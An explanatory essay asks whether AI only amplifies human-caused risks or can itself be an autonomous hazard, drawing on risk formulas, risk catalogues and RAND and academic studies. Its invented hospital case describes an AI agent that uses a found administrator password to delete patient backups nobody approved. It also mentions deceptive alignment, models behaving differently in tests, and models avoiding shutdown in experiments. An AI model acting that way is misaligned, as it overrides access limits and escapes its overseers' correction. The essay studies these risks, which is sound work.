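# AI as an amplifier of human-driven risks and as an autonomous source of harm

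## The question and the terms it needs

Risk assessments mostly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as something that makes existing dangers worse. A government, a criminal group or a careless firm causes the harm, and AI makes that harm more likely or larger. Some assessments also treat AI systems as a possible source of harm in their own right, able to do damage that no person intended. People disagree about whether AI is ever more than an aid to human malice and error. The disagreement matters in practice because dangerous people and dangerous systems mostly require different safeguards.

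Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the first, a man who has lost his job at a water company wants revenge. He asks an AI model to study the company's control software, write a program to attack it and pick the night when the fewest staff are on duty. The model does as he asks, and a town goes without water for a week.

A hospital manager tells an AI agent to cut the computing bill by a third before morning. (An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps on its own.) The agent works out that backup copies of patient records cost the most and tries to delete them, but it lacks permission. It then finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and deletes the backups. The bill falls by a third, but nobody asked for the deletion, and the manager would have forbidden it.

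Are these one kind of risk or two? Those who say one can point out that a manager set the goal, an administrator left a password unsecured and a company sold the agent. On this view, the hospital lost its records through a series of human mistakes, much as the town lost its water through a human crime, and AI supplied skill and speed in both cases. Those who say two will answer that no human at the hospital chose the harmful step, and that the agent got around the only barrier. The usual vocabulary of risk assessment was developed for floods, accidents and terrorists, and it fits the hospital case badly.

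### Hazards, threats and the risk formula

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, whether or not it has intentions, such as a river, a virus, a tank of chlorine or a burglar. A threat is a hazard that has both an aim and the capability to pursue it. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of such terms (DHS, 2010) uses capability to distinguish a threat from an adversary, which may have the intent but lack the means. Exposure is the presence of people or valuable things within a hazard's reach. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard can harm them, and consequence is the damage that results.

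Security analysts often join three of these terms in a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The formula is easiest to follow for a river. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces the formula's use back to nineteenth-century flood forecasts on the Thames. Threat is the yearly chance of a flow above a given size, which hydrologists estimate from past records. Vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails under that flow, and consequence is the loss on the flood plain. For example, if a great flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, the levee has a 20% chance of failing in that flood, and the damage would be $500 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year. Exposure is part of the damage figure, because a flood does little damage on an empty flood plain.

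For a deliberate attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In a DHS example, guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and the security equipment behind them fails 30% of the time, so 3% of attempts get through.

The review committee accepted the three-way split as a way of organising thought, and it judged the department's models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. But it rejected multiplying the factors to estimate the risk of terrorism. Multiplication is sound only if the factors are independent, and they are not when attackers look for weak points.

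The formula can rank sites wrongly when attackers choose their timing. Suppose a depot has a guard on half of all days, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 when the guard is away and 0.1 when the guard is there. Vulnerability then averages 0.5. If the chance of an attempt averages 1% a day, the formula gives a 0.5% daily chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker watches the gate and comes only when the guard is away, the chance of an attempt is 2% on those days and zero on the others. The average is still 1%, but the true daily chance of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.9%. A warehouse with the same 1% rate of attempts and a steady vulnerability of 0.6 has a 0.6% chance, so the formula wrongly ranks it as more dangerous than the depot. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that flaws in such methods can undermine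 decisions about where to spend on protection.

Even flood damage depends partly on how people respond to protection. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages building on the flood plain, which raises the damage when a levee fails. But a higher levee does not affect the weather upstream in the way that a better lock may well affect a burglar's plans.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank's study of AI and global security, applies the formula to AI but warns that it is "a heuristic, and not a literal equation". The study further splits threat into intent × capability. If that product were literal, zero intent would mean zero threat and therefore zero risk. Yet the study's own example of a once-high threat is polio, and a virus has no intent. "Threat" means the chance that something harmful turns up when applied to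 rivers and viruses, but an enemy when applied to terrorists.

Using these terms loosely can lead an analyst to miss harm involving AI. An analyst who looks for an enemy will find one in the water attack, but at the hospital will find a well-meaning manager, score the intent as zero and report no threat, even though the backups are gone. "Hazard" is therefore the safer word for an AI system unless there is evidence that it has an aim of its own.

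### Amplifiers and autonomous hazards

An amplifier, also called a risk factor, makes a harm from another source more likely or more severe. Drought, for example, amplifies a fire that an arsonist starts. AI can act as an amplifier in every term of the formula. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it may extend what hostile groups can do, add opaque systems in which faults go unnoticed, and shorten the time left to respond.

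An autonomous hazard is one whose harm continues or grows without further human intention, even if a person built or released it. Two properties could make a hazard autonomous. Self-direction is choosing harmful steps that no person asked for and adapting them when blocked. Self-propagation is producing more instances of oneself that can do the same, without a person's help.

Either property can occur alone. NotPetya, a malicious program released in 2017, spread automatically between connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target, but it followed fixed instructions. The hospital agent chose its own harmful step but did not copy itself. The model in the water attack had neither property. Biology is a useful comparison because it offers many more examples. Invasive weeds and pathogens spread without intention, and biologists have long had to predict how much harm such organisms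 will do.

Older security vocabulary barely accounts for machines that direct their own actions. DHS reserves the term "adaptive risk" for threats that humans cause intentionally, because people can change their behaviour in response to defences. Its "accidental hazard" comes from negligence, error or unintended failure, and its example is a chemical tank without a concrete barrier. The hospital agent shares features of both, since nobody intended the harm but the agent can look for a way around defences.

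Writers on AI use three further terms for how harm comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. An accident is harm that nobody intended. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they depend on. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides loss of control into sudden and gradual forms. In the sudden form, a single system rapidly becomes far more capable than people and carries out plans that end in catastrophe. According to Chin, the system need not intend this outcome, as long as it is competent enough to make and execute the plans. In the gradual form, AI systems take over more and more human work and people lose their autonomy along the way, without any decisive moment.

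### How catalogues of AI risk record the cause

Lists of AI risks name people as the cause less often than one might expect if AI only amplified human wrongdoing and error. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered the risks named in existing frameworks into one database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of these risks were described in enough detail for the team to code their causes.

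The coding has three variables. "Entity" is whether the harm results from a decision or action by people or by an AI system. "Intent" is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the harm arises before or after the AI system is deployed. Each variable also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases. AI systems account for 42% of the coded risks, people for 38% and "other" for 20%. Intentional and unintentional harms each make up 35%. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and 13% arise before it.

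The entity and intent codes are more informative together than separately. The table sums the shares that Slattery and colleagues report for each combination, across all timings. They omit any combination below 2%, so the totals are slightly too low.

| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI system | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Both, or unclear | 2% | 4% | 12% |

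These frameworks mostly describe people causing harm on purpose and AI systems causing it by accident. The water attack belongs to the largest group in the database, intentional risks caused by humans after deployment, which makes up 18% of all coded risks. The hospital agent is harder to classify. If the loss of the records counts as an unexpected result of cutting costs, the case belongs with the 14% of risks that AI causes unintentionally after deployment. But the agent deleted the backups as a means to its goal, which would put the case among the corresponding 5% coded as intentional.

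The 42% is weak evidence that AI is an autonomous hazard. An AI system that produces toxic text, or performs badly for speakers of a minority language, can count as the causing entity without directing anything. The coders also took each risk as its source document presented it, so the figures reflect how people write about AI, not how likely or severe any risk is. The figures also depend on which documents are included. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates the repository's first version to August 2024, with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. AI's share was then 51% and people's was 34%.

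Intent features more in reports of actual harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. This somewhat favours the amplifier view, though newspapers are also more likely to report a deepfake scandal than a less visible failure inside a firm.

The scheme also has a more basic limit: it records who or what caused a harm, but not whether the harm then continues unaided. NotPetya would count as human and intentional, which is true but omits that it spread by itself. The repository does list "self-proliferation", but as one of several dangerous capabilities that may cause mass harm through malicious people, AI systems with the wrong goals, or malfunction.

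Chin's scheme has seven dimensions. It keeps intent and entity and adds five more:

- competency: whether the system succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do
- polarity: whether one agent or the interaction of several causes the harm
- linearity: whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback and cascades
- reach: whether the harm falls on those involved or on outsiders
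- order: whether it is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

Competency is a useful addition for the hospital case, where the agent did very well at something nobody wanted.

Chin codes six catastrophic risks this way. The entity is "humans" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "AI" for sudden loss of control, and "variable" for cyberattack, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Cyberattack shows how the entity can vary, because the whole attack can take place in the digital world and an AI agent could in theory conduct it with no human involved.

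Chin also traces each risk from hazard to event to consequence. The hazard is a capable model for both weapons and sudden loss of control. In the biological weapon scenario, a malicious person uses the model and releases the weapon, whereas in the loss-of-control scenario the model acts without such a person. Chin avoids the common phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

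### Watching the user or the system

The appropriate safeguards depend on whether people or AI systems cause the harm. For deliberate misuse, Chin lists customer identity checks and efforts to detect and disrupt malicious use. For harm that originates with the AI system, Chin lists ways to see what agents are doing, rules for governing them, and building AI that does not act as an agent. Slattery and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators use training requirements for risks that people cause and technical standards for risks that AI systems cause.

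Each kind of monitoring could miss one of the invented cases. A check on users might have caught the man with the grudge, but it would have passed the hospital manager, a paying customer with an innocent request. A monitor that looks for agents exceeding their permissions might have caught the deletion when the agent used somebody else's password, but it could easily have missed the water attack, in which the model did exactly what its user told it to do.

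A prudent provider would watch both its users and its AI systems, but that doesn't settle how to divide money and legal duties between the two. If a person's intention or mistake drives every AI harm, most of the effort should go into overseeing who gets access, what they ask for, and how carefully they set up and supervise the tools. If some systems direct their own harmful steps or spread without human help, even perfect oversight of users would not address that part of the danger. The Federation of American Scientists therefore says that anyone judging an AI proposal should first ask whether it treats humans, human–AI systems or AI systems themselves as the relevant actor.

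## The claim that AI only amplifies risks people already create

People who call AI an amplifier may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that AI makes existing dangers worse, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong claim is that this is the only way AI causes harm, so every harm results from a person's intention or mistake. The two are easy to confuse because a criminal or an army using AI fits both.

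*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) claims that AI amplifies existing risks, but not that this is the only way AI could cause harm. The research organisation RAND published the study for the US government as report RRA2981-1, after a 2022 law required such an assessment. It compares AI with asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The entry on AI in its summary table begins by stating that AI adds to the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but it also lists "human disempowerment" as a possible result. A chart in the summary separates AI's effects on existing risks from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities whose aims conflict with people's.

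The authors had little evidence about either kind of AI risk. They estimated that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, but gave no figure for AI because they found few data and little rigorous modelling. They also listed no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they were too unsure what one would look like.

### From threat multiplier to risk factor

The weak claim resembles an older idea about climate change. In *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), a board of retired American generals and admirals at the research organisation CNA called climate change a "threat multiplier". Drought and crop failure seldom start a war by themselves, but they can make one more likely where a government is already weak.

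In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a similar case about AI. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent tyranny. An existential risk factor, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, amplifies such a risk or leaves people less able to respond to it. War between great powers is the usual example, since it could push them towards nuclear or biological weapons.

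The authors traced seven pathways to existential risk from AI that already existed in 2022 or was then under development.

| Pathway | How AI contributes | Risk that grows |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rivals cut corners on safety and neglect other dangers | Unaligned general AI; existential risks in general |
| Great-power war | Competition over AI raises tension between states | Nuclear and biological weapons |
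| Malicious use | AI helps people design pathogens or spread disinformation | Engineered pandemics; political division |
| Carbon emissions | Large models need a lot of energy | Climate change |
| Surveillance | Governments can identify and track people on a large scale | Lasting repressive rule |
| Corporate lobbying | Technology firms gain influence over lawmakers | Existential risks in general |
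| Information | Recommendation systems and fake media spread falsehoods | Pandemics, climate change and nuclear war |

Some of these links are better supported than others. The information pathway has a recent example in the false claims about vaccines that spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, when public cooperation mattered a great deal. The authors admitted that the link from AI to engineered pathogens was speculative when they wrote. They aimed to show that the pathways exist, and did not try to measure them or account for AI's possible benefits.

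Their scheme supports the strong claim less than one might expect. Only malicious use requires someone who intends harm. In most of the other pathways, officials seek security and companies seek profit, and the danger is a by-product. They also count unaligned general AI among the risks that an arms race makes worse. In that pathway, today's AI amplifies a danger that comes from a later AI.

### What a multiplier does to zero

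An invented example shows where the two claims part. Take the release of a deadly germ, and let risk be the number of successful attacks to expect in a decade:

Risk = willing actors × chance of being able × chance of success + a

The three factors cover deliberate attacks, and the term *a* covers harm with no willing actor. Suppose that 1,000 people would release the germ if they could, that one in 1,000 of them has the skill and equipment, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. The product is 0.1 attacks a decade, or one a century. If AI coaching makes ten times as many of them able, the product rises to one attack a decade. If nobody is willing, the product is zero with or without AI, and any remaining risk comes from *a*.

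According to the strong claim, a = 0. To treat that claim fairly, the formula must also include human mistakes. They could have their own product, with careless operators in place of willing actors, and the hospital manager's loose instruction might belong there. The term a is then the harm that would remain if nobody were malicious or careless.

Even a small a has different consequences from an a of zero. Suppose a is 0.02 and attackers with AI coaching account for one attack a decade. Since a is only a fiftieth as large as the risk from attackers, a government would sensibly spend most of its money on stopping them. If checks on users then stop 99% of the attackers, their part of the risk falls to 0.01, and two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from a, which further checks on users will not reduce.

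Like the older risk formula, the example has the weakness of treating the factors as independent. AI might also increase the number of willing actors, for example by making an attack look easy to someone who had never considered one. The example also counts every event as equally bad, but a harm with no willing actor could be much smaller or much larger than a germ attack.

### Why AI might remain a tool

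Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the RAND author) and Sayash Kapoor present the most careful case for the strong claim, though they do not fully make the claim themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change a great deal over several decades, while people and organisations stay in charge of it.

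Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people have much the same bodies as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they deny that it must gain power as a result. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, expect such a system to become powerful whatever anyone does, so they focus on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from becoming powerful.

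Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations hand over important decisions to an AI system only after it has done well with less important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal, and people will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They add that high-stakes fields adopt AI slowly. They listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

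Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on controls that work even if an AI system has bad aims. Auditors can test a system before release, monitors can call in a person when it behaves oddly, and circuit breakers can halt it when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of least privilege, each program gets only the access that its task requires. With that rule in place, the hospital agent probably could not have opened the old file that held the administrator's password. They expect firms to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest, with regulators filling the gaps. Their example is Cruise, an aggressive developer of self-driving cars, which lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

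An AI system might pass every test by behaving well until it had enough power to do otherwise. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. They think defenders have the advantage because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

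If all of this holds, people cause most of the remaining harm. When Narayanan and Kapoor write of AI "merely serving as an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society", they are referring to broad social harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and job losses, not all risks from AI. They treat an AI agent that escapes and copies itself separately, as a case of misalignment, in which a system acts against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative".

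Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research could show that it is zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. No measurement today could settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment resembles the asteroid. In terms of the germ example, they think nobody yet knows whether a is zero, but research may show that it is. They leave military AI out of their analysis and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe.

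Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a trial period seems to be the weakest part of their argument. A trial is informative only if a system behaves the same way afterwards, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that AI models increasingly act differently during tests. It also warns that more reliable AI can make oversight harder, because the people watching it grow complacent. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples both supports and weakens their argument. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in an early warning. This failure is a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but these hospitals were already using the tool.

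Slow adoption is also weaker evidence about safety than about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in May 2026 in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of AI's dangers. They explained that slow adoption supports only their forecast for jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares. They noted that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The same would presumably be true of an AI agent that broke into a computer system on its own.

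The reply to Thompson shows how much can depend on the size of *a*. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, and they regard limits on what AI companies may release as an extraordinary step that needs a strong justification, partly because such limits burden the companies that build tools rather than the malicious people who cause the harm. This objection is fair when a malicious person is involved. If a model chose the harmful step itself, governments could restrict only its maker and its user, and the user may have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan's partial answer is that stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure would help against a misaligned system as well as against a criminal.

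### Arguments from AI's dependence and its limits

Some writers have argued that AI is harmless on its own because it depends on people. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people supply AI with its energy, chips, raw materials and networks. They argue that a superintelligent system would know this and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as people need oxygen-producing plants. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step towards such an economy. An AI system might instead persuade people to do its work, but Richards and colleagues think education and software can guard against manipulation, as they do against phishing. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely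 unlikely", though not impossible.

This argument is about extinction and does much less to rule out smaller harms. The hospital agent did not need to be independent of people to delete the backups. Dependence also does not guarantee restraint, since many pathogens kill the hosts they depend on. Enormous harm can also happen without intention, as one of Richards and colleagues' own examples shows. They cite the plants that spread in the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, as evidence that intelligence does not decide which species survive. Scientists believe those plants changed the atmosphere and so helped cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out.

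In *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (Scientific American, 2023), a researcher at UMass Boston's Applied Ethics Center dismissed stories of runaway AI as science fiction. The researcher argued that AI was far from being able to work out the goals and subgoals needed for such a scenario, and that it had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

The first of these limits has not lasted. In another newsletter post of May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for not releasing the prompt, code or logs behind its claim that a team of AI agents built an operating system for $916.92. But they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. AI's access to infrastructure depends mostly on what people choose to connect it to, so that limit could disappear without any technical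 advance.

### Whether extinction needs a human intention

A second RAND study examined the risk of human extinction from AI. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could succeed in killing everyone and set aside whether it would try.

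They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens were a more plausible means. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, it would have to kill all but fewer than one person in two million. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost that lethal. An AI system would still have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

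The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable.

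Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would have to do four things to carry out any of these plans. It would have to (1) adopt extinction as an objective, (2) gain control of the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants, (3) persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough, and (4) keep itself running after society had collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further effort.

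None of this could happen by accident, according to Vermeer. His RAND team likewise wrote, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless an actor was seeking it. That actor could be an AI system, so this falls short of the strong claim. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to.

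The study would also count a nuclear war that killed billions but left some survivors as a failed attempt at extinction, so the difficulty of killing everyone is weak evidence about whether a is zero. Some critics think that Vermeer's team overstated how hard even extinction would be. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI system that had taken control would have no reason to hurry and could use simple methods, as the perpetrators of past genocides did. If so, it would matter less how fast a germ spread or how long a plan stayed secret. But this objection assumes that people have already lost control for good, the step that Narayanan and Kapoor most doubt.

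### Who counts as an actor

Much of the disagreement is about who or what can act. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion on AI into three camps:

- In the "mirage" camp, people think AI is overhyped, and only humans and their institutions act.
- In the "normal technology" camp, the actor is usually a person, firm or army working with AI.
- In the "autonomous power" camp, AI may become an actor itself, or enough of one that its behaviour no longer follows directly from what any human wants.

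The camps also compare AI to different things. Those who see a mirage compare it to cryptocurrency, and those who see a normal technology compare it to steam and electricity. People in the autonomous power camp often use biological analogies, including evolution and pandemics. The Federation considers these analogies imperfect, but it notes that people choose them because they expect AI to differ from earlier technologies in its autonomy and power. The comparison with electricity also assumes that AI will not resist being switched off.

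The Federation of American Scientists finds that AI mainly multiplies what states, criminals and terrorists could already do and does not introduce wholly new forms of violence. Criminals can automate fraud, terrorists can produce more propaganda, and armies can choose targets faster. This finding strongly supports the weak claim. It supports the strong claim much less, because a survey of how these groups use AI is unlikely to find harms that AI causes on its own.

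The Federation considers AI as a threat actor separately. The usual argument is that systems with very different goals may take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because those steps help with almost any goal. Experimenters have seen models take harmful steps of this kind in controlled tests. Critics answer that the tests are artificial and may invite the behaviour, and that a model's ability to act this way under special conditions does not show that it is likely to do so in ordinary use.

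Suppose a power company lets an AI system run its grid and barely supervises it. If AI is only a tool, poor supervision is a vulnerability that becomes dangerous when an attacker exploits it or the equipment fails. But if AI can act for itself, poor supervision alone may be enough for the system itself to become the threat.

### Harms that no person and no AI system intends

Some harms fit neither picture, because AI is neither a tool for causing them nor an agent that chooses them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between two kinds of existential risk from AI. Decisive risk comes from an open takeover, for example by a superintelligence that nobody can control. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that build up, such as severe security weaknesses and the erosion of economic and political institutions. These harms weaken a society until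 a shock it would once have survived brings it down.

Researchers who study "polycrisis", the entanglement of crises in several global systems, have a similar model. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a crisis as what happens when slow-moving stresses meet a sudden trigger. The crisis can then spread, as when a war raises food prices and the resulting hunger brings down a government far away. AI could add to the stresses for years without being the trigger, and an investigator who looked only for the trigger would miss AI's contribution.

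A hypothetical case shows how ordinary the process could be. Every bank in a country buys the same AI system to decide on business loans because it predicts defaults better than any loan officer. In a mild recession, small builders become risky borrowers. The system correctly detects this, and all the banks stop lending to them in the same week. Sound firms go bankrupt, their suppliers follow, and the recession becomes severe. The banks wanted to avoid bad loans, the software worked as promised, and no single bank was careless. In the equation, the number of willing actors is zero, so the damage belongs in a.

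Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, as Narayanan and Kapoor mention. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI systems that each work as intended may be unstable together. Its warning draws on normal accident theory, which sociologists developed for technologies such as nuclear power. According to the theory, serious accidents are to be expected when the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and failures spread faster than the operators can diagnose them. Such accidents can grow out of several small failures, without malice or negligence. If the theory is right, some harms involve nothing that deserves to be called a human mistake.

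A more hopeful theory draws on organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that have run dangerous systems safely for long periods by staying alert and learning from small failures. The Federation doubts that their practices will be easy to copy with AI. These developed within single, tightly controlled organisations, while AI systems often cross company and national borders and act too fast for anyone to deliberate.

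Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the amplifier view, object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on people with hostile aims, such as cyberattackers. They worry instead about capitalism on its present course, in which people and organisations use AI to advance their interests as earlier ones used other machines. We can explain the exploitation and terrible working conditions of the Industrial Revolution without treating the steam engine as an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider harms of this sort extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. On this view, the bank case gets its own product in the equation, with ordinary lenders as the actors, and *a* returns to zero.

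The reply is right that such harms usually need people to keep taking part. The banks renew their contracts every year, and if they went back to loan officers, the damage would mostly stop growing. An autonomous hazard would not stop so easily. But the reply also widens the strong claim, which originally covered bad intentions and mistakes, to include lawful, competent and well-meant decisions. If those count, it is hard to think of any harm from AI without a human cause, and the claim is true almost by definition. It would also be of little use to a banking regulator. Neither checking the banks for misuse nor monitoring the software for disobedience would have revealed a problem. The regulator would have had to ask how many lenders relied on the same system. After the Flash Crash, regulators similarly introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall too far, whether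 people or software are selling.

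## When the AI system, not a person, directs the harm

The hospital agent is a better example of self-direction than the bank case because the agent chose its harmful step, whereas neither a person nor the software chose the harm at the bank. But people readily say that software "decided" or "wanted" something without meaning it literally, so self-direction needs tests that do not depend on such words.

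### Three tests for self-direction

Three questions help to decide whether an AI system directed a harm:

- request: did a person ask for the harmful step?
- stopping: could a person have known about the step and stopped it in time?
- adaptation: does the system change its method when something blocks it?

The request test applies to the harmful step rather than the overall goal, because almost every AI system gets its goal from a person. The hospital manager asked for a smaller bill and would have refused the deletion if the agent had proposed it, whereas the man with the grudge asked for the attack on the water company. Vague instructions are harder to judge. A manager who tells an agent to cut the bill "whatever it takes" has accepted a wider range of steps in advance and cannot disown them as easily. It may help to consider whether the person would have approved the step if they had seen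 it beforehand.

People can also direct a harm by letting it happen, which is why the stopping test matters. If the manager had watched the agent log in with the administrator's password and done nothing, the deletion would have been partly the manager's choice. If the manager could have checked the agent's log but was asleep, the manager was careless, but the agent still made the choice. If the agent finished within seconds or hid its work, ordinary care would not have helped. The degree to which people direct a harm therefore depends on how quickly and visibly the system acts, as well as on the people in charge.

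The adaptation test separates an agent from a malfunction. If the hospital had used an ordinary script with a bug that made it delete backups, a script without permission would have stopped with an error message or repeated the same failed command until morning. The agent looked for another way in. Engineers can use a barrier's past record to estimate how often it will stop a malfunction. Against a system that adapts, they also have to consider every other route to the same result, as with the attacker who watched the depot's gate.

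Adaptation is evidence of self-direction only when a system finds a method that nobody gave it. Some simple machines also adapt. A thermostat turns up the heating when somebody opens a window, and a worm may try several ways into a computer, all of which its author wrote in advance.

A harm is self-directed if no person requested it and the system pursues it by new means when blocked. Both conditions are necessary. Every malfunction passes the request test, because nobody asks for a malfunction. A model that helps a criminal may adapt to each obstacle, but the criminal asked for the harm. When a harm meets both conditions, the stopping test shows how much control people still had.

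### Why consciousness and malice are not required

None of the tests depends on whether the system has experiences or wishes anyone ill. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defended a similar approach in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted something as an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which it behaves).

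Floridi and Sanders added that the answer depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer considers. In one of their examples, a simple machine learns to play noughts and crosses. An observer who sees only its moves would describe a player that improves with practice, while one who also sees the rule by which it updates itself would describe a fixed procedure. Both descriptions are accurate. People who object that an AI model is "only doing arithmetic" have chosen a level of abstraction at which no software could be an agent. At a similar level, a burglar is only a collection of cells. For a hospital deciding which passwords to lock away, the useful level is the one that includes the agent's actions.

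They also distinguished being the source of a harm from deserving blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of something good when it finds a lost child, even though it doesn't understand morality. A program can likewise be the source of something bad, and the sensible response is to modify, disconnect or delete it, which doesn't require deciding whether it is guilty.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how an observer can speak of a machine's aims without looking inside it. He distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as its maker intended, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, they assume that it has goals and information, and will do whatever serves those goals. Anyone who plays against a chess program takes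 the intentional stance, because it is far easier to assume that the program is trying to win than to trace its calculations.

Critics object that this makes aims too easy to attribute, since even a thermostat then "wants" the room to be warm. But the design stance already predicts a thermostat's behavior well enough that the intentional stance adds nothing. In the hospital case it does add something, because someone who knew only what the agent was built to do would have expected it to stop when it lacked permission, while someone who assumed it would do whatever lowered the bill would have worried about stray passwords.

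The agent was not trying to harm the patients, whose records were simply expensive to store. A capable system that ignores side effects can cause harm while pursuing a harmless goal, though malice would make it more dangerous.

### The argument that a person is always upstream

Defenders of the strong amplifier claim can accept all of this and still say that a person stands behind every AI system. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

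1. People build and launch every AI system.
2. Whatever people launch is human-driven.
3. Therefore, every harm that an AI system causes is human-driven.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the second is weak. The first is hard to dispute today, because even when one AI agent starts another, a person started the original agent.

Activists who free mink from a fur farm release them on purpose, but the mink choose where to hunt. If the mink wipe out the water voles along a river, the activists did not choose that and would probably hate it. The same is true of pet owners who released Burmese pythons in Florida. These animals pass all three tests fairly easily, because nobody asked for the killing, nobody could follow each animal, and a mink that finds one bank fenced off will try the other.

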